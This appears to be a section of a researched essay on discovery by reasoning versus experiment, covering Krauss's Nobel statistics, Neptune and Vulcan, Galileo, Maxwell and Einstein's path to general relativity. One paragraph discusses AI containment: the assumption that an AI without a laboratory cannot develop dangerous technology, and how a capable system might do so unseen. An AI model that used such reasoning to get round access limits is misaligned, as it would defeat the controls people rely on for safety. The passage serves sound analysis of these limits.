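# What the history of science says about discovery by reasoning and discovery by experiment

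## What does it mean to discover something by reasoning alone?

Some scientific discoveries have come mainly from thinking hard about information people already had. In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the motion of Uranus to work out where an unknown planet ought to be, and observers in Berlin found Neptune close to that spot the same year. Other discoveries have come from trying things. The chemists who made ammonia production practical in the early twentieth century ran thousands of tests before they had a catalyst (a material that speeds up a reaction) that was both good enough and cheap enough. How much each route contributes is an old question in the history and philosophy of science. It now matters in practice too, because some AI systems can read, calculate and run programs far faster than any person but have no hands. Here, "reasoning system" means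 any AI of this sort, whatever its access to laboratories.

Outside mathematics, the phrase "reasoning alone" is not quite literal. Le Verrier predicted Neptune's position using Newton's law of gravitation and decades of measured positions of Uranus, and someone with a telescope still had to look for the planet. So in every case it helps to distinguish the data that went in, what the reasoning added, and what had to be tested afterwards. Accounts that credit a discovery to pure thought tend to leave out the data or the test.

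### Observing, experimenting and simulating

Observation means recording what happens without intervening, as an astronomer does. An experiment means changing something on purpose, under controlled conditions, and recording the result. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009), someone who looks at a berry on the vine and notes its colour and shape is observing it, while someone who extracts the juice and adds reagents to test for copper is experimenting. Control matters because a person who changes two things at once cannot tell which of them made the difference. *Controlled Experiments* (Schickore, 2024) suggests that an uncontrolled manipulation is arguably not a genuine experiment.

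The usual reason for preferring experiments is that they reveal causes. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems can't skip physical tests by mining large existing datasets. They say such data establish correlations rather than causes, and that data from past conditions are not a reliable guide to new ones without further assumptions.

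The point about causes is too strong, because old observations can settle a question of cause when the right thing happens to have varied. In the nineteenth century, the physician John Snow traced London's cholera to contaminated water, largely by plotting the affected households on a map and comparing them with the water supply. A household's supply did not depend on its social class, so the supply had in effect divided residents into a group that drank contaminated water and a group that did not. Mikhalevich uses the case in *Intervention and Experiment* to argue that control, not intervention, makes a study an experiment, and that control sometimes arises by luck. The narrower definition, which requires intervention, is more useful for a question about systems that cannot intervene in the world. The point about new conditions still holds, because there can be no natural experiment on a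 molecule that has never existed.

A reasoner can seem to need no laboratory when someone else has already done the laboratory work. *Redefining the scientific method* (Krauss, 2024) classifies major discoveries by whether the study behind each one included an experiment. By that rule, the double helix of DNA was discovered without one, because the discovery relied on Rosalind Franklin's X-ray images, which Krauss treats as observation. But someone still had to prepare the DNA and put it in the X-ray beam.

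Simulation means calculating what a system would do from a model of it, on a computer. Typically the model is a set of equations describing continuous change. The program chops time and space into small steps and works out each state from the one before, so that, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) stresses, the output only approximates the solution even of the model's own equations. Two quite different things can therefore go wrong, and engineers have a word for checking each. Verification is the check that the program solves its equations properly. Validation is the check that the equations describe the world well enough for the purpose. The real world does not come into verification at all, as Oberkampf, Trucano and Hirsch (2003), in *Verification, Validation, and Predictive Capability in Computational Engineering and Physics*, point out,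 whereas validation means comparing the results with experimental data. (In practice the two blur, since modellers often pick equations partly because a computer can handle them, and sometimes so that one error cancels another.)

A simulation can be better than an experiment. The encyclopedia gives the example of the solar system, where a good computer model represents the planets' orbits better than any experiment would. But that model is good because its laws have already passed centuries of tests. NASA (2026), in its handbook on models and simulations, uses the term "domain of validation" for the range of inputs over which a model's results agree well with a trusted reference. An engineer can run the model outside that range and get a number with just as many decimal places, but nobody knows how accurate it is. A really new material or machine is fairly likely to fall outside the range.

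From here on, "validation" means testing whether any proposed idea or design, simulated or not, holds up in the real world. This is broader than the engineers' sense of the word.

### Having an idea and showing that it is true

In 1840, the English philosopher William Whewell divided discovery into a "happy thought", the work of developing that thought until it binds the known facts together, and verification. He believed that no rules could produce the happy thought. Twentieth-century philosophers drew a sharper division between a "context of discovery", where ideas come from, and a "context of justification", where people test and defend them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* traces this history, including the spread in the nineteenth century of the view that an idea's merit does not depend on how somebody arrived at it. On that view, an idea is no worse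 for coming from an AI, but it still needs to be tested.

In 1964, the physicist Richard Feynman described how to look for a new law: guess it, compute what would follow from it, then compare the result with nature. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) takes this description as its starting point. The first two steps need no laboratory, but the comparison needs results. Sometimes those results already exist, and a reasoner can complete all three steps with old data. More often, somebody has to collect them.

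A recent case shows the gap between proposing the right hypothesis and knowing that it is right. The microbiologist José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. In 2024, before they had published, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, an AI agent built on a large language model. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) reports that within two days it returned five possible explanations in order of priority, with the team's own hypothesis at the top. Co-Scientist had a large scientific literature to draw on and a well-posed question from someone who had spent years on the problem. Its reasoning added the right hypothesis, which is a great deal and would have saved the team years at the start. But people know the hypothesis was right because of the team's laboratory work, without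 which Penadés would have had five ranked guesses.

Philosophers use the term underdetermination when several theories fit all the available data. More thought can sometimes decide between them, by finding a contradiction in one theory or a forgotten measurement that rules out another. If the theories agree on everything anyone has recorded, deciding between them requires a new observation or experiment.

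The time it takes to compare an idea with nature varies widely, and Bisht and colleagues give a rough scale. A proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical arguments line by line, accepts a proof or reports the error within seconds. A quantum-mechanical calculation on a proposed material takes hours and yields only a proxy for what the chemist wants to know, whether the material is stable. Trying to make the material can take months, and researchers must interpret the result before it counts as evidence.

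Discovery can be faster in mathematics than in experimental science because mathematicians establish claims by proof rather than physical experiment, a difference King (2026) notes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*. An AI can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a computer can then check every step, so no part of the process has to happen outside a computer. This is a large part of why AI systems have got so far with proofs, and it is also why their success there is weak evidence about what they could do in chemistry without a laboratory.

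### Four meanings of "no laboratory"

People who say that an AI has no laboratory may have any of four situations in mind.

- **Sparse data.** The system has a handful of observations and nothing else. This is the setting of the much-repeated claim that a powerful enough mind could arrive at general relativity as a serious hypothesis after a few video frames of a falling apple.
- **The published record.** The system has all the papers, data sets and textbooks available at a given date. For a language model without a search tool the date is its knowledge cutoff, after which no text enters its training data.
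- **The record plus simulation.** The system can also write programs, analyse data and calculate what a molecule, an engine or an epidemic would do.
- **Commissioned experiments.** The system has no equipment, but it can ask people or firms that do have some.

Suppose a car keeps cutting out after about twenty minutes' driving, and a mechanic has to find the fault.

With sparse data, the mechanic has only that sentence. Trouble with the fuel, ignition or wiring could cause the problem it describes. A clever mechanic can list the possibilities, but even ranking them by how common they are draws on experience of other cars, which the mechanic in this example doesn't have.

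The mechanic can also consult the published record, which includes the car's service history, the workshop manual and other owners' complaints. The history shows that nobody has changed the fuel filter in eight years, and owners of the same model complain of an ignition sensor that fails when hot. The mechanic now has two likely causes without having left the chair. But the record has gaps, and another garage may have tried a new sensor last spring without writing it down. Science has the same problem on a larger scale. Researchers have a good deal of tacit knowledge, practical skill that they learn by doing and seldom write down, and they often drop failed lines of work without publishing anything. Bisht and colleagues describe this in the search for new battery materials, where several groups may try a family of candidates and set it aside without reporting it.

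The mechanic can go further by simulating the fuel system. In the simulation, a clogged filter starves the engine at full load on a motorway but hardly at all in slow traffic. This car cuts out in traffic, so the mechanic suspects the sensor. The reasoning is good, but the conclusion may still be wrong, because the simulation describes the car as it left the factory. Perhaps a wire has been rubbing against a bracket since somebody repaired the bumper, which neither the simulation nor the service history includes.

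Finally, the mechanic rings the owner and asks them to open the bonnet, start the engine from cold, warm the sensor with a hairdryer and see whether the engine dies. The mechanic still hasn't touched the car, but has learned the result of a change that somebody else made on purpose and watched. If the engine does die, the owner can validate the diagnosis by fitting a new sensor and driving for a week.

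That telephone call is why commissioned experiments do not belong under "no laboratory". Laboratory access is the ability to have physical experiments done, whether by one's own machines or by other people. In *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, a review of AI systems that act on physical specimens, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) similarly insist on assessing the whole connected system, including the people. When a program chooses each experiment and a person carries it out, the two are doing experimental science together, even though the program is not a robot. Co-Scientist had laboratory access in this way through Gary Peltz of Stanford University, who asked it for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a kind of scarring. It picked three, and Peltz picked two based on decades of expertise. Google DeepMind reports that in tests on live human liver cells, two of the AI's choices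 blocked the scarring and neither of Peltz's showed any benefit.

The border between reasoning alone and experiment is not always clear. *Kosmos* (2025) describes an AI system that takes a research goal and a data set and spends up to twelve hours alternating between reading papers and analysing the data. It does no bench work, so it belongs with reasoning from the published record plus simulation. But if the data are newly measured, the system has more than the published record, and if it can request another data set, it has begun to commission experiments. New observations are similarly hard to classify. Pointing a telescope at the place Le Verrier named was not an experiment, but he needed it, and it has to count as a test made afterwards.

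The question of what a system could discover without a laboratory mainly concerns the two middle situations, where it has the published record alone or the record plus simulation. Sparse data is the extreme case. Studying it helps show the limits of inference, but a modern language model is never in that position because it has already taken in a vast amount of text. A system that can commission experiments can find out whether it is wrong, though it may be slow or depend on other people's goodwill.

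### Why the answer matters for AI

Some plans for keeping advanced AI safe rely on a containment assumption, a belief that an AI cannot do something because people deny it some kind of access to the world. A common one is that an AI without a laboratory cannot produce new and dangerous technology. If thought can replace experiment, that belief is false, and a very capable system could develop such technology quickly and unseen, because it would order no chemicals and involve no technicians who might notice something odd. If thought cannot replace experiment, laboratory work limits progress however fast the system thinks, since even an automated laboratory has to wait for cells to grow and reactions to finish. The answer may well differ between fields. Tomašev and colleagues expect progress to be uneven, and faster in fields where a computer can check the result. In that case, the same restriction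 could delay a new drug for years without delaying new mathematics at all.

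## How often have major discoveries been made without an experiment?

In a 2024 study, Krauss tried to answer this question by classifying 761 major discoveries, including the double helix, which Krauss classes as a discovery without an experiment. Of these discoveries, 533 won Nobel Prizes between 1901 and 2022, and the other 228 come from seven textbooks that each list a hundred great scientists and their discoveries. Krauss used the main publication for each discovery, which for a Nobel discovery is the prize-winning paper, to record whether the researchers had collected observational data, whether they had run an experiment, and whether they had tested a proposed explanation.

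Researchers used observation in 94% of the discoveries, hypothesis testing in 81% and experiment in 75%. They used all three in 71%. Subtracting the share with an experiment from the share with an observation splits the discoveries into three groups.

| What the main paper contained | All 761 discoveries | The 533 Nobel discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| An experiment | 75% | 82% |
| Observation but no experiment | 19% | 13% |
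| Neither | 6% | 5% |

So about 190 of the 761 discoveries had no experiment in the main paper, and about 45 of those had no new observations either. (Krauss also reports a different 25%, the share of discoveries since 1900 that lacked at least one of the three elements. The share since 1900 that lacked an experiment was 23%.)

The share of major discoveries made without an experiment depends heavily on which list is used. The two columns together imply that roughly 40% of the discoveries without a Nobel Prize had no experiment, compared with 18% of those with one. The textbook lists include discoveries from well before the first Nobel Prizes in 1901, and Krauss names Copernicus and Darwin among those who made their discoveries without experimenting.

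Fields differ too, though Krauss breaks the figures down by field only for the full combination of observation, experiment and hypothesis test. About half of the Nobel discoveries in astronomy, and in economics and the social sciences, lacked at least one of the three, as did a quarter of those in physics. In chemistry and medicine the share was about one in ten, in a slightly wider set of discoveries since 1900. These figures are upper limits on the share made without an experiment, because some of the discoveries may have lacked only observation or a hypothesis test. So at most about a tenth of the major discoveries in chemistry and medicine, the fields that produce new drugs and materials, came from papers with no experiment in them.

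### What the papers without an experiment rested on

Einstein's 1905 paper on the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal, is one of Krauss's examples of a discovery without an experiment. But the German physicist Philipp Lenard had already found by experiment that brighter light releases more electrons without making them any faster, which was hard to reconcile with the idea that light is a wave. Einstein explained this by proposing that light delivers its energy in packets whose size depends on its frequency, and he derived a formula for the most energy an electron could carry away. The American physicist Robert Millikan then spent years testing the formula, and in 1916 published measurements that agreed with it. Krauss's coding leaves out Lenard's and Millikan's experiments because Einstein did not do them, and the double helix is a similar case.

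This makes both the 6% and the 25% too high, perhaps by a lot, as estimates of the share of discoveries that needed no experiment. The 25% is also a flawed guide to what a reasoning system could do with the published record, because most of those discoveries relied on newly collected observations. Examples include the discovery of pulsars (rapidly spinning stars that emit regular radio pulses) and of the accelerating expansion of the universe. Neither involved an experiment, but reading could not have replaced the telescope observations.

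The 6% is closer to reasoning alone. Krauss gives three examples of discoveries with neither observation nor experiment:

- Roger Penrose's 1965 proof about black holes showed what must happen inside a collapsing star if general relativity is correct.
- Feynman diagrams are a way of organising calculations about particles.
- A Nash equilibrium is a situation in which no player of a game can do better by changing strategy alone.

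The first example is a theorem about a theory that astronomers had already tested, and the other two are tools for calculating or thinking. None is a new substance, organism or machine. Three examples are too few to characterise a group of about 45 discoveries, but they suggest that it leans towards mathematics.

### Theorists and experimenters in the physics prize

People have compared the numbers of theorists and experimentalists most often in physics. Inside Science's *How (Not) to Win a Nobel Prize in Physics* (2018) puts the split at roughly two-thirds experimentalists and one-third theorists.

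The balance between theoretical and experimental work among Nobel laureates has varied so much over time that figures from one period are a poor guide to others. Gingras and Wallace (2008), in *Why it has become more difficult to predict Nobel Prize winners*, counted 67 laureates between 1941 and 2000 whose work was mainly experimental and 49 whose work was mainly theoretical. Theorists outnumbered experimenters by 15 to 3 from 1961 to 1970, but experimenters led by 20 to 3 from 1981 to 1990. They link the decades when theorists did well to the arrival of major new theories. Jones and Weinberg (2011), in *Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity*, dated the work by when the laureates did it instead of when they won. They estimate that the share of prize-winning physics with an important theoretical component peaked at 46% in 1933, shortly after physicists had worked out quantum mechanics.

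The split also depends on how many people do each kind of work. *The Nobel prize in physics* (Karazija and Momkauskaitė, 2004) found that a theorist has a better chance of winning than an experimenter. If that is right, experimenters win most of the prizes because there are so many more of them, and the two-thirds figure doesn't measure which kind of physicist makes more discoveries per person.

Nor does the winner's job reveal which came first, the idea or the observation. Schindler (2025), in *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery*, went through the physics prizes from 1972 to 2024, treating a prize for two separate contributions as two awards. That gave 71 awards, of which 33 were for finding a new kind of thing or a new property of a known one. In 14 of the 33, theorists had predicted the thing before anybody observed it. In the other 19 the observation came first and the correct explanation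 followed. Yet nine of the 14 awards for predicted discoveries went to experimenters alone, so a count of laureates would credit them entirely to experiment. (It can go the other way. Five of the 19 awards for things observed first went only to theorists.)

Schindler also found that the median wait for a correct explanation was one year when the observation came first, while the median wait for an observation was 38 years when the prediction came first. Part of the gap may reflect the committee's preference for rewarding very difficult experiments. Some explanations also took decades. Superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some very cold materials, went unexplained for 46 years. Still, physicists in this set usually explained a surprise much sooner than they found out whether a prediction was true. A system that produced predictions faster would not by itself have shortened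 the wait for an observation.

### Where the instruments came from

Theorists depend on measurements made with instruments that somebody had to invent. Krauss (2026), in *Discovery tools*, found that 149 of the 533 Nobel discoveries, or 28%, were new methods or instruments. The ten that later laureates used most include the electron microscope, the laser, the centrifuge and PCR, a way of copying a small sample of DNA millions of times. Their inventors developed all ten through observation and experiment.

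Inventors of new instruments usually started from a fault in an existing one. The Swedish chemist Theodor Svedberg built the ultracentrifuge, which spins samples fast enough to separate very small particles, because the microscopes of the time could not measure them well enough. His student Arne Tiselius then ran into the limits of the ultracentrifuge and invented electrophoresis, which separates molecules by moving them through a fluid with an electric field. In Germany, Ernst Ruska refined one electron lens after another until the electron microscope worked. A reasoning system could learn about some of these faults from published papers, but knowledge of others is tacit.

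However, the claim about all ten depends on a substitution. Krauss's main list of the ten most used tools includes the statistical methods that Ronald Fisher set out in 1925. These never won a Nobel Prize, so Krauss replaced them with the particle detector for the comparison with other Nobel discoveries. Fisher needed little more than a calculator and other people's data, so at least one tool on the main list came largely from reasoning about data.

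More recent research supports the same conclusion. In *The Rising Dominance of Methods Across Science*, Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann (2026) used a program to sort more than 3 million articles from 1980 to 2019 by whether their main contribution was a new method. The share of methods papers rose from about 20% to about 40%, with the sharpest change in the early 1990s. Among the most-cited 1% of papers, the share grew by about 0.1 percentage points a year before 1988 and by more than 3 points a year between 1988 and 1991.

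Krauss and colleagues trained the program on titles and abstracts from ten pairs of journals, one in each pair specialising in methods, and it sorted those papers with 94% accuracy. "Methods paper" therefore means roughly a paper that reads like those in methods journals. Those journals publish papers on algorithms and software as well as laboratory equipment, and Krauss and colleagues' main explanation for the rise is the spread of cheap computers. They do not report how much of the increase came from software. If much of it did, a reasoning system could develop a growing share of new methods without a laboratory, at least until someone has to try them on a real sample.

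### The theories that never won

Gingras and Wallace note that in almost all cases experiments had to confirm a theory rigorously before the theorist could win a Nobel Prize. *The Nobel prizes in physics for astrophysics and gravitation* (2021) defends this requirement by arguing that physics is a science of nature. According to *A dataset of publication records for Nobel laureates*, laureates receive the prize an average of 17 years after doing the work. Peter Higgs and François Englert waited 49 years, until the Large Hadron Collider had found the particle their theory predicted. Stephen Hawking died without a prize, and Inside Science points out that no one had observed the radiation he predicted black holes would emit.

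Krauss's figures of 6% and 25% underestimate how many important ideas come from theory, because they leave out ideas that may be correct but that no one has managed to test. They also make untested theory look far more reliable than it is. If theorists proposed a hundred new particles and experimenters eventually found five, a list of prizes would include only the five. Textbook lists of great discoveries have the same gap. Failed experiments are missing too, but an experimenter often learns of a failure within days, while a wrong theory can survive until someone builds the equipment that refutes it.

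Prejudice against theory also lowers the figures for the early years. Drawing on the Nobel archives, Physics World's *Nobel population 1901-50* (2001) describes a physics committee that resisted rewarding theorists until after the First World War. The first outright theorist to win was Max Planck, who received the 1918 prize. Planck and Einstein each waited 12 years after their first nominations because the committee was sceptical of quantum physics and relativity. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré received 51 nominations and never won. There is no Nobel Prize for mathematics, the subject in which reasoning alone goes furthest, so mathematical work enters the Nobel set only when it helps physics or economics.

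### From a share of discoveries to a share of progress

Even if the share of discoveries made without an experiment were still 25% after correcting for all these biases, that would not mean a quarter of scientific progress needs no laboratory. Krauss's method gives every discovery the same weight, so PCR, which researchers used in ten later major discoveries, counts as much as a discovery that led to nothing else. A list of discoveries also leaves out most of the work that turns a discovery into something people can use, such as clinical trials or the thousands of tests behind the ammonia catalyst. Much of that work is physical, so leaving it out probably makes laboratories look less important than they are.

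Even with better data, it would be hard to divide the credit between observations and ideas. Schindler argues that discovering a new kind of thing takes both an observation and an at least partly correct idea of what the thing is. If both are necessary, asking how much credit each deserves is like asking how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width. Without experiments, we would have lost the 6% too, because Penrose would have had no well-tested theory of gravity to start from.

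The figures also show how people made their discoveries, which was not always the only possible way. For most of the period since 1901, chemists could not calculate the behaviour of a complicated molecule, so they tested it. Some of the discoveries in the 75% might now be possible by simulation. The 25% would then underestimate what a modern reasoning system could discover without experiments, but Krauss's data don't show by how much.

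The counts do support the narrower conclusions that people have made major discoveries without running an experiment themselves, that these were not rare accidents, and that they were least common in chemistry and medicine. But Krauss coded each paper for what the researchers themselves did. For a system that has only the published record, it matters more whether all the data a discovery needed were already in print. They were for Einstein's photoelectric paper but not for the discovery of pulsars, yet both are in the 25%.

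## Which advances in physics came mainly from theory, and what did they rest on?

Physics has the most famous cases of theorists predicting something before anyone had observed it. In nearly all of them, the measurements the theorist needed had already been published, as they had for Einstein's photoelectric paper. The same methods have also led very good physicists to predict things that do not exist. Those failures deserve as much attention as the successes, because at the time they looked much the same.

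### Galileo's tied bodies

The best candidate for a discovery by thought alone is an argument that Galileo published in 1638. Aristotle had taught that heavy bodies fall faster than light ones. If that is right, a musket ball tied to a cannon ball should hold it back, because the musket ball is slower, and the pair should fall more slowly than the cannon ball alone. But the pair is also heavier than the cannon ball, so it should fall faster. This contradiction disappears if all bodies fall at the same speed.

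The philosopher James Robert Brown argues in *Why Thought Experiments Transcend Empiricism* that this argument gives us knowledge of nature that does not come from experience. Galileo used no new data in moving from Aristotle's theory to his own. The conclusion is not a truth of logic either, since bodies could have fallen at speeds that depended on their colour. Galileo's argument would not rule that out, because tying two red things together does not make a redder thing. Brown thinks we grasp a law like this by a kind of intuition, much as some mathematicians believe they perceive numbers and sets.

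John Norton, a historian and philosopher of physics, replies in *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism* that a thought experiment is an ordinary argument in picturesque form, which can transform what people already know about the world but cannot add to it. He points out that people can invent thought experiments for opposite conclusions. In one, a helicopter rotor repeatedly doubles in radius and halves its speed. With a suitable design, the lift stays the same at every step, so an infinitely large rotor would apparently hold up a helicopter without turning. In the other, a motionless rotor, which produces no lift, keeps doubling in size, so the infinite, motionless rotor produces no lift either. If we perceived laws directly, we would need a way to tell which perception was wrong, and Brown does not supply one. If both thought experiments are arguments, at least one has a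 false premise or a bad step, and somebody can look for it.

Galileo's argument has a premise of this sort, that nothing except weight affects the speed of fall. Norton (1996), in *Are Thought Experiments Just What You Thought?*, imagines a parachute of thin gold leaf tied to a gold nugget. The pair falls at a speed between those of its two parts without contradiction, because a solid nugget as heavy as the pair would have a different shape.

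The history also favours Norton. El Skaf (2018), in *The Function and Limit of Galileo's Falling Bodies Thought Experiment*, traces the argument to an unpublished manuscript of about 1590, where Galileo used it to support a different theory, that a body's speed depends on its density relative to the air or water around it. By 1638 he was using it on the way to the view that all bodies would fall equally in a vacuum. Both times he restricted it to bodies of the same material. So the argument counts against weight as a cause of faster fall, but whether lead and wood fall together has to be tested by dropping them. Galileo's own book also appeals to experiment. Just before the argument, in a passage given in *Galileo on Aristotle and Acceleration*, a character reports that he has tried it and that a cannon ball lands less than a hand's span ahead of a musket ball.

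Physicists kept testing for centuries whether all bodies fall alike. In the 1980s some proposed that chemical composition might slightly affect how fast a body falls, a possibility Galileo's argument could not rule out. The French satellite MICROSCOPE later compared platinum with titanium in orbit, and the two fell alike to within a few parts in a thousand trillion.

### Neptune, and then Vulcan

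By the 1840s astronomers had followed Uranus for about sixty years, and they had older records from observers who had mistaken it for a star. Uranus had drifted from its calculated path by much more than their measuring errors. Le Verrier assumed that Newton's law was right and asked what unseen body could be causing the drift, which meant running the usual calculation backwards, from the pull to the planet. To reduce the number of unknowns, he assumed that the planet moved in nearly the same plane as the others. He started from a distance about twice that of Uranus, which continued a rough pattern in the spacing of the known planets.

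Johann Galle and Heinrich d'Arrest found Neptune on the first night they looked, within one degree of the place Le Verrier had given them. A new star chart let them search quickly by comparing it with the sky. The rest of Le Verrier's prediction was much less accurate. He put the planet at 36 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, when it is at 30, and estimated its mass at about twice the true figure. The errors partly cancelled, since a heavier planet further away would have pulled on Uranus in much the same way during the decades his data covered.

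In 1859 Le Verrier reported a similar problem with Mercury. Its perihelion, the point in its orbit closest to the Sun, moves slowly round the Sun. The pull of the other planets explains about 530 arcseconds of this movement per century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Le Verrier found an excess of 38 arcseconds, which later astronomers corrected to 43. As he had before, he kept Newton's law and proposed unseen matter, this time a planet or a group of small bodies inside Mercury's orbit. A country doctor then reported seeing a dark spot cross the Sun. Le Verrier believed him, and the planet was named Vulcan. Observers looked for it for decades, often during eclipses, but it does not exist, and their scattered sightings never agreed.

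Le Verrier predicted Neptune and Vulcan by the same reasoning, from very good data. In both cases the data underdetermined the answer, because either an unseen mass or a slight error in the law of gravity could explain them. Astronomers decided between these explanations with telescopes. If anything, his success with Neptune made Vulcan more convincing than it should have been.

### Maxwell's waves

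James Clerk Maxwell, working in the 1860s, had the results of decades of experiments on charges, currents and magnets, above all those of Michael Faraday. Faraday had shown that a changing magnetic field produces an electric one. Maxwell added a term to the equations that made the converse true as well, so that a changing electric field produces a magnetic one. With both effects in place, the fields can sustain each other and travel through empty space as a wave. In modern notation the wave's speed is

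c = 1/√(ε₀μ₀)

where ε₀ and μ₀ are constants that describe the strength of electric and magnetic forces. Nobody needs to measure any light to find them. Wilhelm Weber and Rudolf Kohlrausch had published the necessary measurement in the 1850s, using charges and currents on a laboratory bench, and it gave Maxwell about 311,000 kilometres per second. Hippolyte Fizeau had measured the speed of light at about 315,000. Maxwell concluded that light was an electromagnetic wave.

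Maxwell's reasons for the extra term were partly wrong. He reached it through a mechanical model in which tiny vortices filled space. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* that physicists later discarded the vortices but kept the equations. Maxwell died in 1879. The direct test came in 1887 and 1888, when Heinrich Hertz used electric sparks to make waves several metres long and showed that they reflected and bent as light does.

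Maxwell also believed that the waves needed a medium, the aether. In 1905 Einstein's special relativity did without it. The Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz had a theory that kept the aether and made the same observable predictions, so physicists chose between the two by reasoning about which was simpler and more coherent. They did so only after experimenters had spent years failing to detect the Earth's motion through the aether.

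### What Einstein had to work with

In special relativity, the laws of physics are the same for everyone moving at a steady velocity, and no influence travels faster than light. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly at any distance, so the two theories could not both be exactly right. Einstein began trying to reconcile them in 1907 and finished in November 1915.

New experiments played a smaller part in Einstein's work on gravity than in his earlier discoveries. Norton (2020), in *Einstein's Conflicting Heuristics*, suggests that the most important empirical result guiding him was an old one, that all bodies fall with the same acceleration. Einstein first tried to rewrite Newton's theory of gravity to fit special relativity. In the resulting theory, a body's acceleration as it fell depended on its sideways speed and internal energy, so a spinning or heated object would fall differently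 from a still, cold one. He gave the theory up because it contradicted the result that all bodies fall alike.

Einstein then considered a box accelerating through empty space. Everything a passenger lets go of seems to drop at the same rate, because the floor is accelerating toward it. He assumed that no experiment inside the box could distinguish this acceleration from standing still in a uniform gravitational field. By 1911 he had used this assumption, his principle of equivalence, to work out that gravity slows clocks and bends light.

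Another thought experiment led Einstein to geometry. According to special relativity, a moving rod is shorter along its direction of motion. Measuring rods laid around the rim of a spinning disk therefore shrink, while rods laid across the disk do not. More rods are needed to go around the rim than if the disk were still, so the measured circumference is more than π times the diameter. If school geometry fails for a rotating observer, it may fail in a gravitational field too. (Norton uses this as another example of a thought experiment with rivals, since other physicists argued from the same disk that the circumference would be less than π times the diameter, or exactly π times.) Einstein's friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, showed him that nineteenth-century mathematicians had already worked out the geometry of curved spaces.

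### How the requirements narrowed the equations

Newton's theory describes gravity with one quantity at each point, the potential φ, and one equation:

∇²φ = 4πGρ

Roughly, the density of matter ρ determines how the potential φ curves from place to place, and G is a constant that sets the strength of gravity. Einstein replaced φ with ten quantities, together called the metric, which give the distances and times between nearby events. He needed an equation linking the curvature of space and time to the matter in them, and it had to meet several requirements.

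- For weak gravity and slow motion it had to give Newton's results, which astronomers had confirmed for two centuries.
- It had to conserve energy and momentum.
- It had to keep the same form whatever coordinates a physicist used to label places and times. The name for this is general covariance.
- All bodies had to fall alike. Einstein met this requirement by having a falling body follow the straightest available path through curved space and time, which does not depend on what the body is made of.

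The equation he eventually reached is

Gμν = (8πG/c⁴) Tμν

where Gμν is a particular measure of curvature, Tμν describes energy and momentum, and the G in the fraction is Newton's constant. The requirements leave remarkably little choice. In 1971 the mathematician David Lovelock proved that in four dimensions, if the left-hand side involves nothing beyond second derivatives of the metric and conserves energy and momentum, it has to be this one, apart from an overall factor and one possible extra term. Agreement with Newton fixes the factor. The extra term, the cosmological constant, could have any size, including zero. Einstein added it in 1917 and later dropped it, and cosmologists brought it back after astronomers found in 1998 that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. Reasoning had narrowed the question to a single number, and people then had to measure it.

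### Three years with the wrong theory

Einstein's route to general relativity was much harder than Lovelock's proof makes it look. Straumann (2011), in *Einstein's 'Zürich Notebook' and his Journey to General Relativity*, says that Einstein missed the final theory "within a hair's breadth" in late 1912. Janssen and Renn (2015) explain how in *Arch and scaffold*. Einstein's notebook from that winter contains the equations he would publish on 4 November 1915. He wrote next to them that this was probably the right answer, but then rejected them. He was treating a choice of coordinates, which is a convenience like a choice of map projection, as part of the law. The cut-down equations that resulted did not work for a rotating observer.

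In June 1913 Einstein and Grossmann published a different theory, which historians call the *Entwurf* ("outline") theory. Its equations kept their form only in some coordinate systems. Two months later Einstein found what looked like a proof that generally covariant equations, which keep their form in all coordinate systems, could not work. He argued that they would allow the same matter around an empty region to produce different gravitational fields inside it. The correct equations are in fact generally covariant. Much later he realised that the supposedly different fields all described the same physical situation.

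Einstein had an early sign that the *Entwurf* theory might be wrong. In June 1913 he and his friend Michele Besso used it to calculate how far Mercury's perihelion should move. Janssen and Renn (2021) examine their surviving notes in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*. The first answer was 1,821 arcseconds a century, more than three times the combined effect of the other planets, because the two men had used a mass for the Sun that was ten times too large and the formula squares that mass. With the mistake corrected, the theory gave 18 arcseconds. The discrepancy to be explained was 45, give or take 5. They tried adding the effect of the Sun's rotation, but this was far too small and in the wrong direction. Einstein kept quiet about the result and carried on with the theory. Janssen and Renn think this was perfectly rational, since explaining less than half of a discrepancy is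 disappointing but does not refute a theory.

In 1911 Einstein calculated that the Sun would bend starlight by 0.83 arcseconds, about half the correct figure. German astronomers travelled to Crimea to test this during the eclipse of August 1914, but war broke out and the Russians detained them.

The *Entwurf* theory lasted partly because it passed the checks Einstein could make at his desk. It agreed with Newton for weak gravity and conserved energy and momentum, which made it hard for him to abandon, according to *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence* (2022). He may also have made an arithmetical error about rotation that he did not discover until he repeated the calculation in 1915. That September he found that the theory failed for a rotating observer after all, and in October he found a mistake in his argument that its equations were the only possible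 ones. *From the Berlin "ENTWURF" Field Equations to the Einstein Tensor I* (2012) quotes his letter of 28 November to the physicist Arnold Sommerfeld, in which he called the old equations "entirely untenable" and gave the 18 arcseconds as one of his reasons.

By then he had presented four papers on four successive Thursdays. The first went back to the equations in the notebook. The second made them generally covariant by supposing that all matter is electromagnetic, which is false. The third dealt with Mercury. For each orbit the new theory gives an extra advance, in radians, of

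6πGM / [c²a(1 − e²)]

where M is the mass of the Sun, a is half the length of Mercury's orbit and e describes how elongated the orbit is. Astronomers already knew all of these, so Einstein had nothing to adjust. Over a century the advance adds up to 43 arcseconds. The fourth paper, on 25 November, removed the false assumption about matter and added the missing term. The Mercury result survived the change because it depends only on the field in the empty space around the Sun.

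### How much of general relativity was theory?

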